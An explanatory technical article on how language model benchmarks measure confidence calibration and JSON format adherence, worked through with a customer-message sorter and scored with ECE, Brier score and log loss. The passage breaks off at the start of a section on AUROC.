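# Measuring confidence calibration and output-format adherence in language model benchmarks

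## What calibration and format adherence mean, and how a benchmark measures them

Benchmarks for language models usually report accuracy, the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. Calibration and format adherence are two other properties of the same answers. A model is well calibrated if the confidence attached to its answers matches how often those answers are correct. It adheres to a format if its output has the form that the prompt or a program requires, such as a data record with certain fields. An accurate model can still do badly on either one. It may give its wrong answers the same high confidence as its correct ones, or it may put a correct answer in text that a program cannot read.

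### From question to score

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The starting text is the prompt, and what the model adds is the output.

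A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the outputs, though terminology varies. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), calls a set of tasks an "evaluation" and a single question a "test item", and notes that others call the set a benchmark. Most benchmarks run automatically, with no person judging individual answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted guidance on such tests in early 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

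Take a company that uses a language model to sort the messages its customers send. The model must reply in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a text format in which programs exchange data as named fields with values. For the message "I was charged twice in March", a good reply would be:

```json
{"category": "billing", "confidence": 0.9}
```

To test the model, the company collects 1,000 old messages that its staff have already sorted. For each one, the test software fills a template with the instruction, the permitted categories, the required reply format and the message itself. A scoring program extracts the category from the model's output, either by reading the output as JSON or by searching it for a pattern, and compares it with the reference answer, which is the category the staff chose. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The accuracy is the average score over the 1,000 messages.

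Small choices in how a benchmark is run and scored can change the result substantially. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) drew on three years of maintaining a widely used program for running benchmarks and found that switching between two common prompt styles changed some models' accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, averaging over all questions gives a result several points different from averaging the 57 subject scores. If 600 of the company's messages concern billing and only 20 concern account access, it must also choose whether to average over messages or over topics.

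Biderman and colleagues also explain that benchmarks restrict the form of answers because programs cannot, in general, reliably recognise that two answers such as "billing" and "a problem with a payment" mean the same thing, except by using a language model of the kind under test. A short list of permitted answers avoids this problem, but a model can then lose the point for a correct answer that isn't in the required form.

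### Three failures behind one score

Three replies to the message about the double charge show what an accuracy figure can leave out. In this example, the scoring program parses the output strictly as JSON.

| Output | Readable as JSON | Category | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"category": "delivery", "confidence": 0.95}` | yes | wrong | 0 |
| `{"category": "billing", "confidence": 0.9` | no, the closing brace is missing | right | 0 |
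| `{"category": "account", "confidence": 0.4}` | yes | wrong | 0 |

All three replies lower the accuracy by the same amount, but they need different repairs. The reply with 0.95 is the most dangerous, because a program that acts on high-confidence replies will send the message to the delivery team. In the broken reply, the model had sorted the message correctly, and a second attempt or a small correction would fix it. The reply with 0.4 is wrong, but its confidence is low enough that a rule passing every message below 0.7 to a person would catch it. A check on format alone would accept both wrong categories.

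A more lenient scoring program would search the text for the first category name, find "billing" in the broken reply and award the point, raising the model's accuracy with no change in the model. Biderman and colleagues point out that without the extraction code or the outputs, a reader can hardly separate a model's compliance with the format from the correctness of its answers. In one of their examples, GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model, answered the easy part of ARC, a set of mostly four-option questions. It scored 72.4% when the software compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, but 26.5%, about what guessing would give, when it had to pick the letter of the right option. Biderman and colleagues examined the model's outputs in tests of this kind and traced the near-random scores to its failure to follow the task and its format. Such errors may not show in aggregate figures,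 so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to read transcripts, especially those of failed runs.

### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this at every level of confidence:

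P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If the message sorter is calibrated, about four in five of the replies it marks 0.8 will match the staff's categories. Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, so one wrong answer at 0.8 doesn't show that the sorter is miscalibrated, since about a fifth of such answers should be wrong. A test on a finite number of messages can only approximate the definition, and later sections cover the formulas for doing so.

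Calibration and accuracy are separate properties. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note that a model that always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. That model would still be wrong on 300 of the company's 1,000 messages. A model can also be more accurate than another but worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the smaller network's confidence closely matched its accuracy.

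The constant 0.7 also doesn't help the company find the 300 errors. Suppose a second sorter also gets 700 messages right, but gives a confidence of 0.9 to 500 messages, of which it gets 450 right, and 0.5 to the other 500, of which it gets 250 right. Both sorters are perfectly calibrated and equally accurate. If the staff check 500 messages by hand, they can use the second sorter's confidence to pick the ones marked 0.5 and correct 250 errors, leaving 50. With the first sorter they can only choose at random, which leaves about 150 errors. The second sorter has better discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

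Discrimination depends only on the order of the confidence figures. If the second sorter gave 0.99 instead of 0.9 and 0.8 instead of 0.5, it would rank the messages exactly as before, and staff who checked the lowest figures first would find the same errors. But it would no longer be well calibrated, because only half the answers marked 0.8 would be right. A program set to act on anything above 0.75, for example, would act on every message, including those the sorter got wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider calibration the more useful of the two properties in deployment. The example supports this view where software applies a fixed threshold, but less so where people review the least certain cases first.

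A model can also decline to answer, which is called abstention. The sorter might return "unknown" for a message that reads only "Please help". Plain accuracy scores an abstention 0, the same as a wrong category, so guessing never lowers the model's score.

### Schemas, valid output and correct values

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values of an output. The company's schema could look like this:

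```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "category": {"enum": ["billing", "delivery", "account", "technical", "unknown"]},
    "confidence": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1}
  },
  "required": ["category", "confidence"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The word "enum" introduces a closed list of values. The last two entries require both fields and forbid any others. Without "unknown" in the list, the model could not abstain in a valid reply.

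For an output to be schema-valid, a program must be able to read it, and it must fit the schema. A program can't read the reply with the missing brace. A reply with the category "refunds" and the confidence "high" can be readable JSON and still fail, because "refunds" is not on the list and "high" is not a number. According to OpenAI's guide *Structured Outputs*, the company's older "JSON mode" produces valid JSON but doesn't ensure that it fits a given schema, while the newer feature ensures both.

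Value accuracy is the share of fields whose contents are correct, which neither part measures. In the sorter's reply, only the category has a reference answer, so value accuracy depends only on whether the category is right. The confidence figure has no reference value and needs the calibration measures. If the company added a field for the order number, a reply with the right category and the wrong number would have a value accuracy of 50%.

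Output that follows a schema can still contain many wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, then compared each field of the output with a checked answer. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, produced schema-valid output 99.3% of the time but got only 79.8% of the values right. Part of this gap comes from strict matching, which counts "United States" as wrong where the reference has "American". Some of it comes from actual errors, such as when a model listed a musician as an "American country music artist" though the source text did not support the word "American".

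High validity is not assured either. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson and Pennington, 2026) asked leading models of the time to extract data from PDF documents, and none produced a valid output on a financial reporting schema with 369 fields. Validity on a schema with two fields, like the sorter's, is therefore weak evidence of validity on one with hundreds. Validity and the accuracy of the contents can even move in opposite directions. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 models with five ways of writing the prompt. It found that choosing the prompt for valid structure helped smaller and less reliable models most, but also increased the number of errors in the contents. A benchmark that reported only validity would show the improvement and miss the added errors.

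Developers can also force valid output through constrained decoding, in which software blocks, at each step, every token that would break the required format. After the sorter writes `{"category": "`, it can choose only tokens that begin one of the five permitted names. This prevents "refunds" and the missing brace, unless the model reaches its length limit before it finishes. The sorter can still choose the wrong permitted name, since "delivery" fits the schema as well as "billing" does. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) also warns that the values inside a valid JSON object may be wrong.

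### When no person reads the output

A person reading a reply with a missing brace barely notices it, but a program that expects JSON stops, queries the model again, or drops the message. This failure at least appears in an error log. If the JSON is valid but the category is wrong, the program sends the message to the wrong team and continues without logging an error. Singh and colleagues warn that a single error of this kind can pass undetected through every later system that uses the record.

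Confidence is the only field in the sorter's reply that could reveal such an error in time. Suppose the company lets its software act alone on every message marked 0.95 and accepts that one in twenty will be sorted wrongly. If only 80% of those answers are correct, one in five will be sorted wrongly, and nobody will notice until customers complain. Guo and colleagues made the same argument for earlier systems, saying that a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network is unsure about an obstacle, and that an automated diagnosis with low confidence should go to a doctor. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense extend the argument to AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions by itself, where confidence can determine whether the system acts, asks the user or stops. Their position paper has no experiments of its own, but the reasoning holds for any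 program that applies a threshold.

Format adherence comes first in practice, because the program has to read the reply before it can use either field. Even a well-calibrated confidence figure is useless if the JSON is broken.

### Origins

Confidence measurement comes from weather forecasting. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he proposed one based on the squared difference between the stated probability of rain and what happened, and he also compared stated probabilities with how often it rained. Guo and colleagues extended this work to modern neural networks in 2017, using classifiers that choose from a fixed set of labels. Automatic format checking for language models developed in 2023 with *Instruction-Following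 Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which has 541 prompts covering 25 types of instruction that a simple program can verify, such as a minimum number of words or an answer entirely in JSON. OpenAI introduced its JSON mode the same year and added adherence to developers' own schemas in August 2024.

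## How a confidence figure is obtained from a model

The message sorter in the example includes its confidence as a number in its reply. A benchmark can also derive a figure from the token probabilities the model computes as it writes, from how often it gives the same answer, or from whether it answers at all. These methods can give quite different figures for the same answer. Some don't work with every model, because many companies let customers see the text but not the token probabilities.

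| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | token probabilities | none for one answer, more to score every permitted answer |
| Probability of "True" | token probabilities | one short request |
| Stated confidence | text | a few tokens, or one short request |
| Repeated sampling | text | one full run per sample, often ten |
| Grouping answers by meaning | text | the samples, plus a comparison of their meanings |
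| Hedging and refusal | text | none, or one short request |

### Probability of the answer's tokens

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the tokens before it:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

If the permitted answers form a short list, software can compute this product for every answer and divide each one by the sum of the products, so that the figures add up to 1.

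Suppose a customer writes "There's a charge on my account I don't recognise". The model has a single token for each of four categories but splits "unknown" into two tokens, "un" and "known". The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Category | Token probabilities | Product | With length normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| billing | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| account | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| delivery | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
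| technical | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| unknown | 0.05 × 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Sum | | 0.94 | 1.10 |

The confidence in "billing" is 0.60 / 0.94 = 0.64. The missing 0.06 belongs to text outside the list, such as an introductory phrase.

Each additional token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so long answers tend to get low scores. Length normalization corrects for this by taking the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens. In the example, it raises "unknown" from 0.04 to 0.20 and lowers the confidence in "billing" to 0.60 / 1.10 = 0.55. This overcorrects, because "known" raises the score with its high probability even though no other category starts with "un" and the model has no choice left to make. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) proposes counting only the tokens at which the permitted answers diverge, which gives "unknown"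 a score of 0.05 and "billing" a confidence of 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63. This method also cut decoding steps by 88% to 96% on the paper's three largest label sets.

Token probabilities measure how likely the model is to write certain words, not how likely its answer is to be correct. Training a model to follow instructions and chat can widen the difference between the two. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models on MMLU before and after this training. The accuracy of Qwen3 4B rose from 68% to 73%, but its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.04 to 0.24.

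The product also becomes useless for long text. If each token in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of 0.99, the product is about 0.00004. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested a refined version that multiplies a confidence for each token. The resulting figures fell towards zero for both correct and incorrect answers.

### Probability of "True"

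*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) introduced a method that avoids multiplying token probabilities over the whole answer. The model first answers the question. It then gets a second prompt with the question and that answer, and chooses whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. Software takes the probability of "A" as the confidence, called P(True). If the sorter gives "A" 0.72 and "B" 0.08, and the software counts only these two, the confidence in its category is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90.

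The length of the answer doesn't matter, because the software reads the probabilities at a single position. The software also doesn't need full access to the model. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a test that requests only the 20 most probable tokens and looks up "A" among them. The Anthropic researchers got encouraging results with P(True) on a range of tasks, and the results improved further when they showed the model several of its own sampled answers before asking it to judge one.

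P(True) still depends on token probabilities and shares their distortions. Müller and colleagues found that many recent models gave almost every answer a P(True) near 1, whether or not the answer was correct. P(True) also covers only the chosen answer, so it would not show the company that "account" was the most likely alternative to "billing".

### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. The test in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* shows the model the question and its full answer, requests a number from 0 to 100 in a fixed format, and divides that number by 100.

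A prompt can also offer a verbal scale. Cook and Song used five phrases, from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident", and counted them as 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used seven, from "very low" to "very high", and spread them evenly from 0% to 100%. The lowest phrase counts as 20% in one test and 0% in the other. The choice of numbers affects calibration but not discrimination.

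The confidence figures that models state are often clustered near the maximum. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them and got 57.2% right. The AUROC of its stated confidence, which is the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.554, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Using the spread of the model's first-token probabilities instead gave an AUROC of 0.701 on the same questions.

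The figure also depends on the form of the request. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models to give their confidence as a percentage and, separately, as one of five verbal labels. The two formats should rank the questions similarly if they measure the same thing, but their rank correlation was only 0.13. A benchmark that uses a single wording can't show how much of its result comes from that wording.

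One way to get a finer figure is to read the probabilities of the digits the model could have written. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the software stops after "0." and averages over the ten possible next digits:

c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05), for d from 0 to 9.

A confidence figure can be computed from the probabilities a model assigns to the first decimal digit of its stated confidence. If these are 0.6 for "9", 0.3 for "8" and 0.1 for "5", weighting the midpoint of each digit's range (0.95, 0.85 and 0.55) by its probability gives a confidence of 0.88, though the model's text would most likely begin "0.9". This method needs token probabilities, so it loses the main advantage of asking the model for its confidence, which is that asking works without them.

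### Repeated sampling and agreement

Software can run the same prompt several times, take the most common answer, and use that answer's share of the runs as the confidence. If the sorter puts the message about the unknown charge under "billing" in six of ten runs, the answer is "billing" with a confidence of 0.6.

The result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At temperature T, software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 1, the sorter writes "billing" about 60% of the time. At 0.5, each probability is squared, so 0.60 and 0.20 become 0.36 and 0.04, and after rescaling the sorter writes "billing" about 88% of the time. A typical set of ten runs then gives a confidence of 0.9, although the model and the message are the same.

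Ten runs are also a small sample. If the true share of "billing" answers is 60%, more than a third of sets of ten runs would contain five or fewer. When the answer is a single word written without reasoning, sampling at a temperature of 1 only estimates what the token probabilities give exactly. Sampling is more useful when the token probabilities are hidden, or when the model reasons first, because separate runs can then take different routes to an answer.

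Agreement among a model's repeated answers can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students drew from older GPT-4.1 models, 50 per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, the full GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of these. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often but were about as accurate. Asking other models doesn't fully solve the problem, since Ding also found signs that GPT and Claude models tend to choose the same wrong options.

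Agreement between samples also has to be computed without the answer key. Cacioli reports an almost perfect AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples, but it is calculated from the number of correct samples, which a company can't know for a new message.

### Grouping free-text answers by meaning

Suppose the company also asks the model for a sentence explaining why the customer wrote. Ten samples, all worded differently, could include eight that describe a duplicate charge and two that describe a price increase. Matching the exact text counts ten different answers and gives a confidence of 0.1, whereas grouping the answers by meaning gives the duplicate charge a confidence of 0.8.

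Another summary of the groups is semantic entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of samples in each group.

Semantic entropy is 0 if all samples mean the same thing and about 2.3 if ten samples have ten different meanings. If eight of the ten share one meaning and the other two share another, it is 0.50. Semantic entropy can rank answers by uncertainty, but it is not a probability, so it must be converted to one before anyone can test its calibration. The share of samples in the largest group with the same meaning can be tested without conversion.

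Grouping the answers usually takes a language model. For arithmetic questions, Müller and colleagues used a follow-up prompt to extract the final number from each answer, then grouped equal numbers. For multiple-choice questions, they used one to check whether each answer concluded that a given option was correct. They warn that this step can merge different answers or split equivalent ones, and that it is harder for open questions. If a question is ambiguous, several groups can all be right, and the low agreement then looks like doubt about the facts.

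### Hedging and refusal

Phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not sure" in a model's output can also indicate uncertainty, as can a refusal to answer. A program can search for these phrases or have another model label them, but a phrase doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, and short answers often contain no such phrases. Recording whether the model answered gives only two levels of confidence, and a refusal can have causes other than doubt, such as a rule against a topic.

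Ghosh and colleagues tested refusal by scoring a correct answer 1 point, a wrong answer −2 and a refusal 0. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than refusing only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models refused 26.8% of the time when they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and then decide, in a separate step, whether to show each answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Every model withheld wrong answers more often than correct ones on every question set, so the choice carries information about correctness. But the share of answers withheld ranged from 4% to 83%, and on the same questions a model can withhold many answers or few depending on its general readiness to answer.

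### A comparison on short labels

Few studies compare these methods under the same conditions. Cook and Song tested most of them on eleven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and five text classification datasets with 3 to 151 labels. Two of the datasets, Banking77 and CLINC150, sort users' requests by intent, much as the company's sorter does. The averages in the table exclude the two smallest Llama models. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome.

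| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, product | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| Token probabilities, length-normalized, diverging tokens only | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.185 | 0.211 |
| P(True) | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Stated percentage, after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Verbal scale, after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
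| Agreement among ten samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |

The choice of method barely affects accuracy but does affect discrimination. Methods that score token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77 across all variants, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for stated confidence and sampling. Replacing the labels with single letters, which is faster because the model writes only one token, preserved discrimination but lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

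The verbal scale had the best average calibration but separated correct from wrong answers less well than a percentage. Cook and Song attribute the weaker separation to the scale's few levels, which leave many answers tied. Part of the better calibration may come from the conversion to numbers. "Very confident" counts as 80%, close to the average accuracy of 72%, while models tend to give higher figures when they choose their own percentage. Calibration also varied widely between models. Qwen 3.5 9B reached an ECE of 0.053 with length-normalized token probabilities, lower than any model's ECE with the verbal scale.

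The models did not reason before answering, and Cook and Song used one prompt for each method and dataset. They sampled only at a temperature of 0.5, which makes the samples more likely to agree, as in the worked example. The low score for sampling is therefore evidence only about short labels at that temperature.

### Long answers

Müller and colleagues got nearly the opposite ranking for long answers to science and mathematics questions. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven datasets and applied every method to the same responses. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic set to 2,403 on GPQA.

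Stated confidence clustered at a few high values. For models trained to follow instructions, it did not correlate with accuracy, though some reasoning models, notably OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss family, did slightly better. Only agreement on the final answer across ten samples per prompt was well calibrated. Each sample here contained its own chain of reasoning, so agreement was more informative than it was with one-word labels.

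Ding's warning about confident errors still applies despite this finding. The students sampled GPT-4.1 with prompts that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. When they asked GPT-4.1 mini for such reasoning, its error rate on high-agreement GPQA answers fell from 39% to 28%, which is still too high for a program that accepts such answers automatically.

The results of Ghosh and colleagues fall between the two comparisons. On 842 questions of fact and mathematics, agreement among ten samples had a worse ECE than verbal labels (0.070 against 0.037) but a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The labels had a low calibration error because they stayed close to the average accuracy, so they did little to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Agreement separated them about twice as well but used about ten times as much compute.

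### What changes the stated figure

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models state higher confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed six chat models MMLU questions, each with one of its four options given as the answer. The same answer text appeared either in the model's earlier turn or in the user's message. The table shows how much higher the ECE was when the answer appeared in the model's turn.

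| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.072 | 0.076 | 0.235 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.091 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.002 | 0.193 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.045 | 0.347 | 0.436 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.252 | 0.121 | 0.268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.126 | 0.315 | 0.191 |
| Average | 0.098 | 0.179 | 0.261 |

Average confidence rose too, by 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.27 for the verbal scale. To use this, the company could send each category back in a new user message and ask for a rating there. The gain might be smaller than the table suggests, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested all four options of each question. Three of those are wrong, so anything that lowers confidence overall tends to reduce the ECE, while the sorter's own answers are right much more often than one time in four.

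A confidence figure also depends on whether the model gives it before or after reasoning. If a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, the best figure it can give before reasoning is 0.6, for all ten attempts. After reasoning, it can give a higher figure for the six correct attempts and a lower one for the other four. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question, and confidence afterwards as an estimate of whether this particular answer is right.

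They trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to state their confidence both before and after reasoning, and compared them with versions that stated it only once. On mathematics problems, the 30-billion version that stated its confidence only beforehand had an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508. Its confidence was almost the same for every problem and close to its average accuracy. The version trained to state both figures had a similar ECE, 0.022, and its confidence after reasoning had an AUROC of 0.797. The contrast was smaller at 7 billion parameters, where confidence stated only beforehand had an AUROC of 0.681. These models were trained for the purpose, so a prompt alone may not produce the same difference. Cook and Song found a small effect of order without training or reasoning. The AUROC was 0.658 for percentages stated after the label and 0.618 for those stated before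 it.

### What stated confidence reveals

Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence reflects anything the model has worked out about its answer. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, in three open-weight model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted one linear formula that uses the activations to predict how often the model answers a question correctly, and another that uses them to predict the confidence it states. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy formula's predictions correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence.

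Each formula corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when it states a figure. In a related test, they compared the activations for high and low confidence with those for high and low accuracy. The similarity reached 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating but fell to −0.63 when it asked for a rating and then a solution in one reply. The second result therefore doesn't show what happens when a model rates an answer it has already reasoned through.

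Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, give a more favourable account. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, whose stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71. They found that activations at the token just after an answer, before the model reached the request for a rating, later determined the stated figure. When they copied these activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The activations also explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. They take this as evidence that the model evaluates its answer automatically rather than inventing a figure on request.

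In Kumaran's later study of eight models, stated confidence predicted whether a model would later show or withhold its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. For the four models that did not reason first, Kumaran removed the part of a verbal-scale rating that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision to show or withhold the answer (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49), which suggests that the extra information is about whether the model will stand by its answer. A confidence figure can therefore come from a real internal assessment and still predict that decision better than it predicts correctness.

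In models that reason before answering, however, stated confidence separated correct from wrong answers better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran attributes this to the models' uncertainty being spread over the whole reasoning, so that the probabilities at the final answer capture only a small part of it. Stated confidence is also the figure users see, and for many closed models it is the only one available without paying for repeated runs.

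## How confidence is scored against correctness

Scoring confidence requires a confidence figure for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. Most current benchmarks already provide both, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. There are several ways to combine them, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose, for example, that two models each answer ten questions and get seven right.

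| | Confidence | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 10 | 7 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 7 | 6 |
| | 0.3 | 3 | 1 |

Model A's confidence scores can't help a person find its errors, and neither can those of the message sorter that always gave 0.7. A person who checks only Model B's three low-confidence answers will find two of its three errors.

### Calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), software sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen ranges of equal width. In each bin it compares the share of correct answers with the average confidence. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

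ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Model A's answers all fall in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.7, so its ECE is 0. Model B's answers fall in two bins. In the upper bin, accuracy is 6/7 (0.857) and confidence is 0.9, a gap of 0.043. In the lower bin, accuracy is 1/3 and confidence is 0.3, a gap of 0.033. Model B's ECE is therefore 0.7 × 0.043 + 0.3 × 0.033 = 0.04. Model A has the better ECE, even though its confidence can't be used to identify which answers are wrong.

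A reliability diagram plots the same bins as points, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Model A has one point, on the diagonal. Model B has one point slightly below it, at 0.9 confidence, and one slightly above it, at 0.3 confidence. The diagram shows the direction of each gap, which ECE discards by taking absolute values.

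Some benchmarks report the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error instead, which squares the gaps before averaging them:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (accuracy_b − confidence_b)² )

The RMS calibration error is never smaller than ECE on the same bins, and it gives large gaps more weight. If 90% of a model's answers fall in bins with no gap and the other 10% fall in a bin with a gap of 0.5, the ECE is 0.05 and the RMS calibration error is 0.16. For Model B, whose two gaps are similar, both measures are 0.04.

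### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score needs no bins. It takes the squared difference between confidence c and outcome y for each answer, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages over all N answers:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

Model A's seven correct answers contribute 0.3² = 0.09 each, and its three errors contribute 0.7² = 0.49 each, for an average Brier score of 0.21. Model B's score is 0.154. Lower scores are better, so Model B ranks ahead of Model A.

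A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 explains the reversal. For answers grouped by confidence,

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, which is the square of the RMS calibration error. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it rises when confidence separates easy questions from hard ones. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy.

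| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Model B | 0.002 | 0.058 | 0.210 | 0.154 |

Model B loses 0.002 through imperfect calibration and gains 0.058 by separating its answers into a more accurate group and a less accurate one, but ECE measures only the calibration error.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model reports c. The expected score is

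p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on the reported confidence, and the first is zero only when c = p. If p is 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.33 and reporting 1 gives 0.40. The squaring is essential because if the penalty were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, the average penalty would be 0.48 for an honest report of 0.6 but only 0.40 for a false claim of certainty.

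ECE is not proper, because a model can bring it close to zero by reporting its overall accuracy for every answer. On a small test, reporting the true probability for each answer can give a higher expected ECE than reporting their mean for every answer. For example, a model might have a 0.9 chance of being right on each of seven questions and a 0.3 chance on each of three others. If it reports those probabilities, its ECE on the ten answers averages 0.129, because chance alone shifts the accuracy in both bins. If it reports the mean, 0.72, for every answer, its ECE averages 0.089.

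Log loss is another proper scoring rule. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened:

log loss = −(1/N) × Σ [ y ln c + (1 − y) ln(1 − c) ]

Model A has a log loss of 0.61 and Model B 0.49, so log loss ranks them in the same order as the Brier score. Log loss penalizes confident errors much more heavily. Model B's single error at 0.9 accounts for nearly half of its total. At a confidence of 0.99 that error would add 4.6 to the total, and at 1 it would make the total infinite, whereas no answer can add more than 1 to the sum behind the Brier score. Language models often output a confidence of 100%, so evaluators who use log loss have to cap the figures. The cap then determines the penalty for a wrong answer at full confidence, which is 6.9 with a cap of 0.999 and 9.2 with a cap of 0.9999.

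### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination alone. It compares every correct answer with every wrong one and counts how often the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

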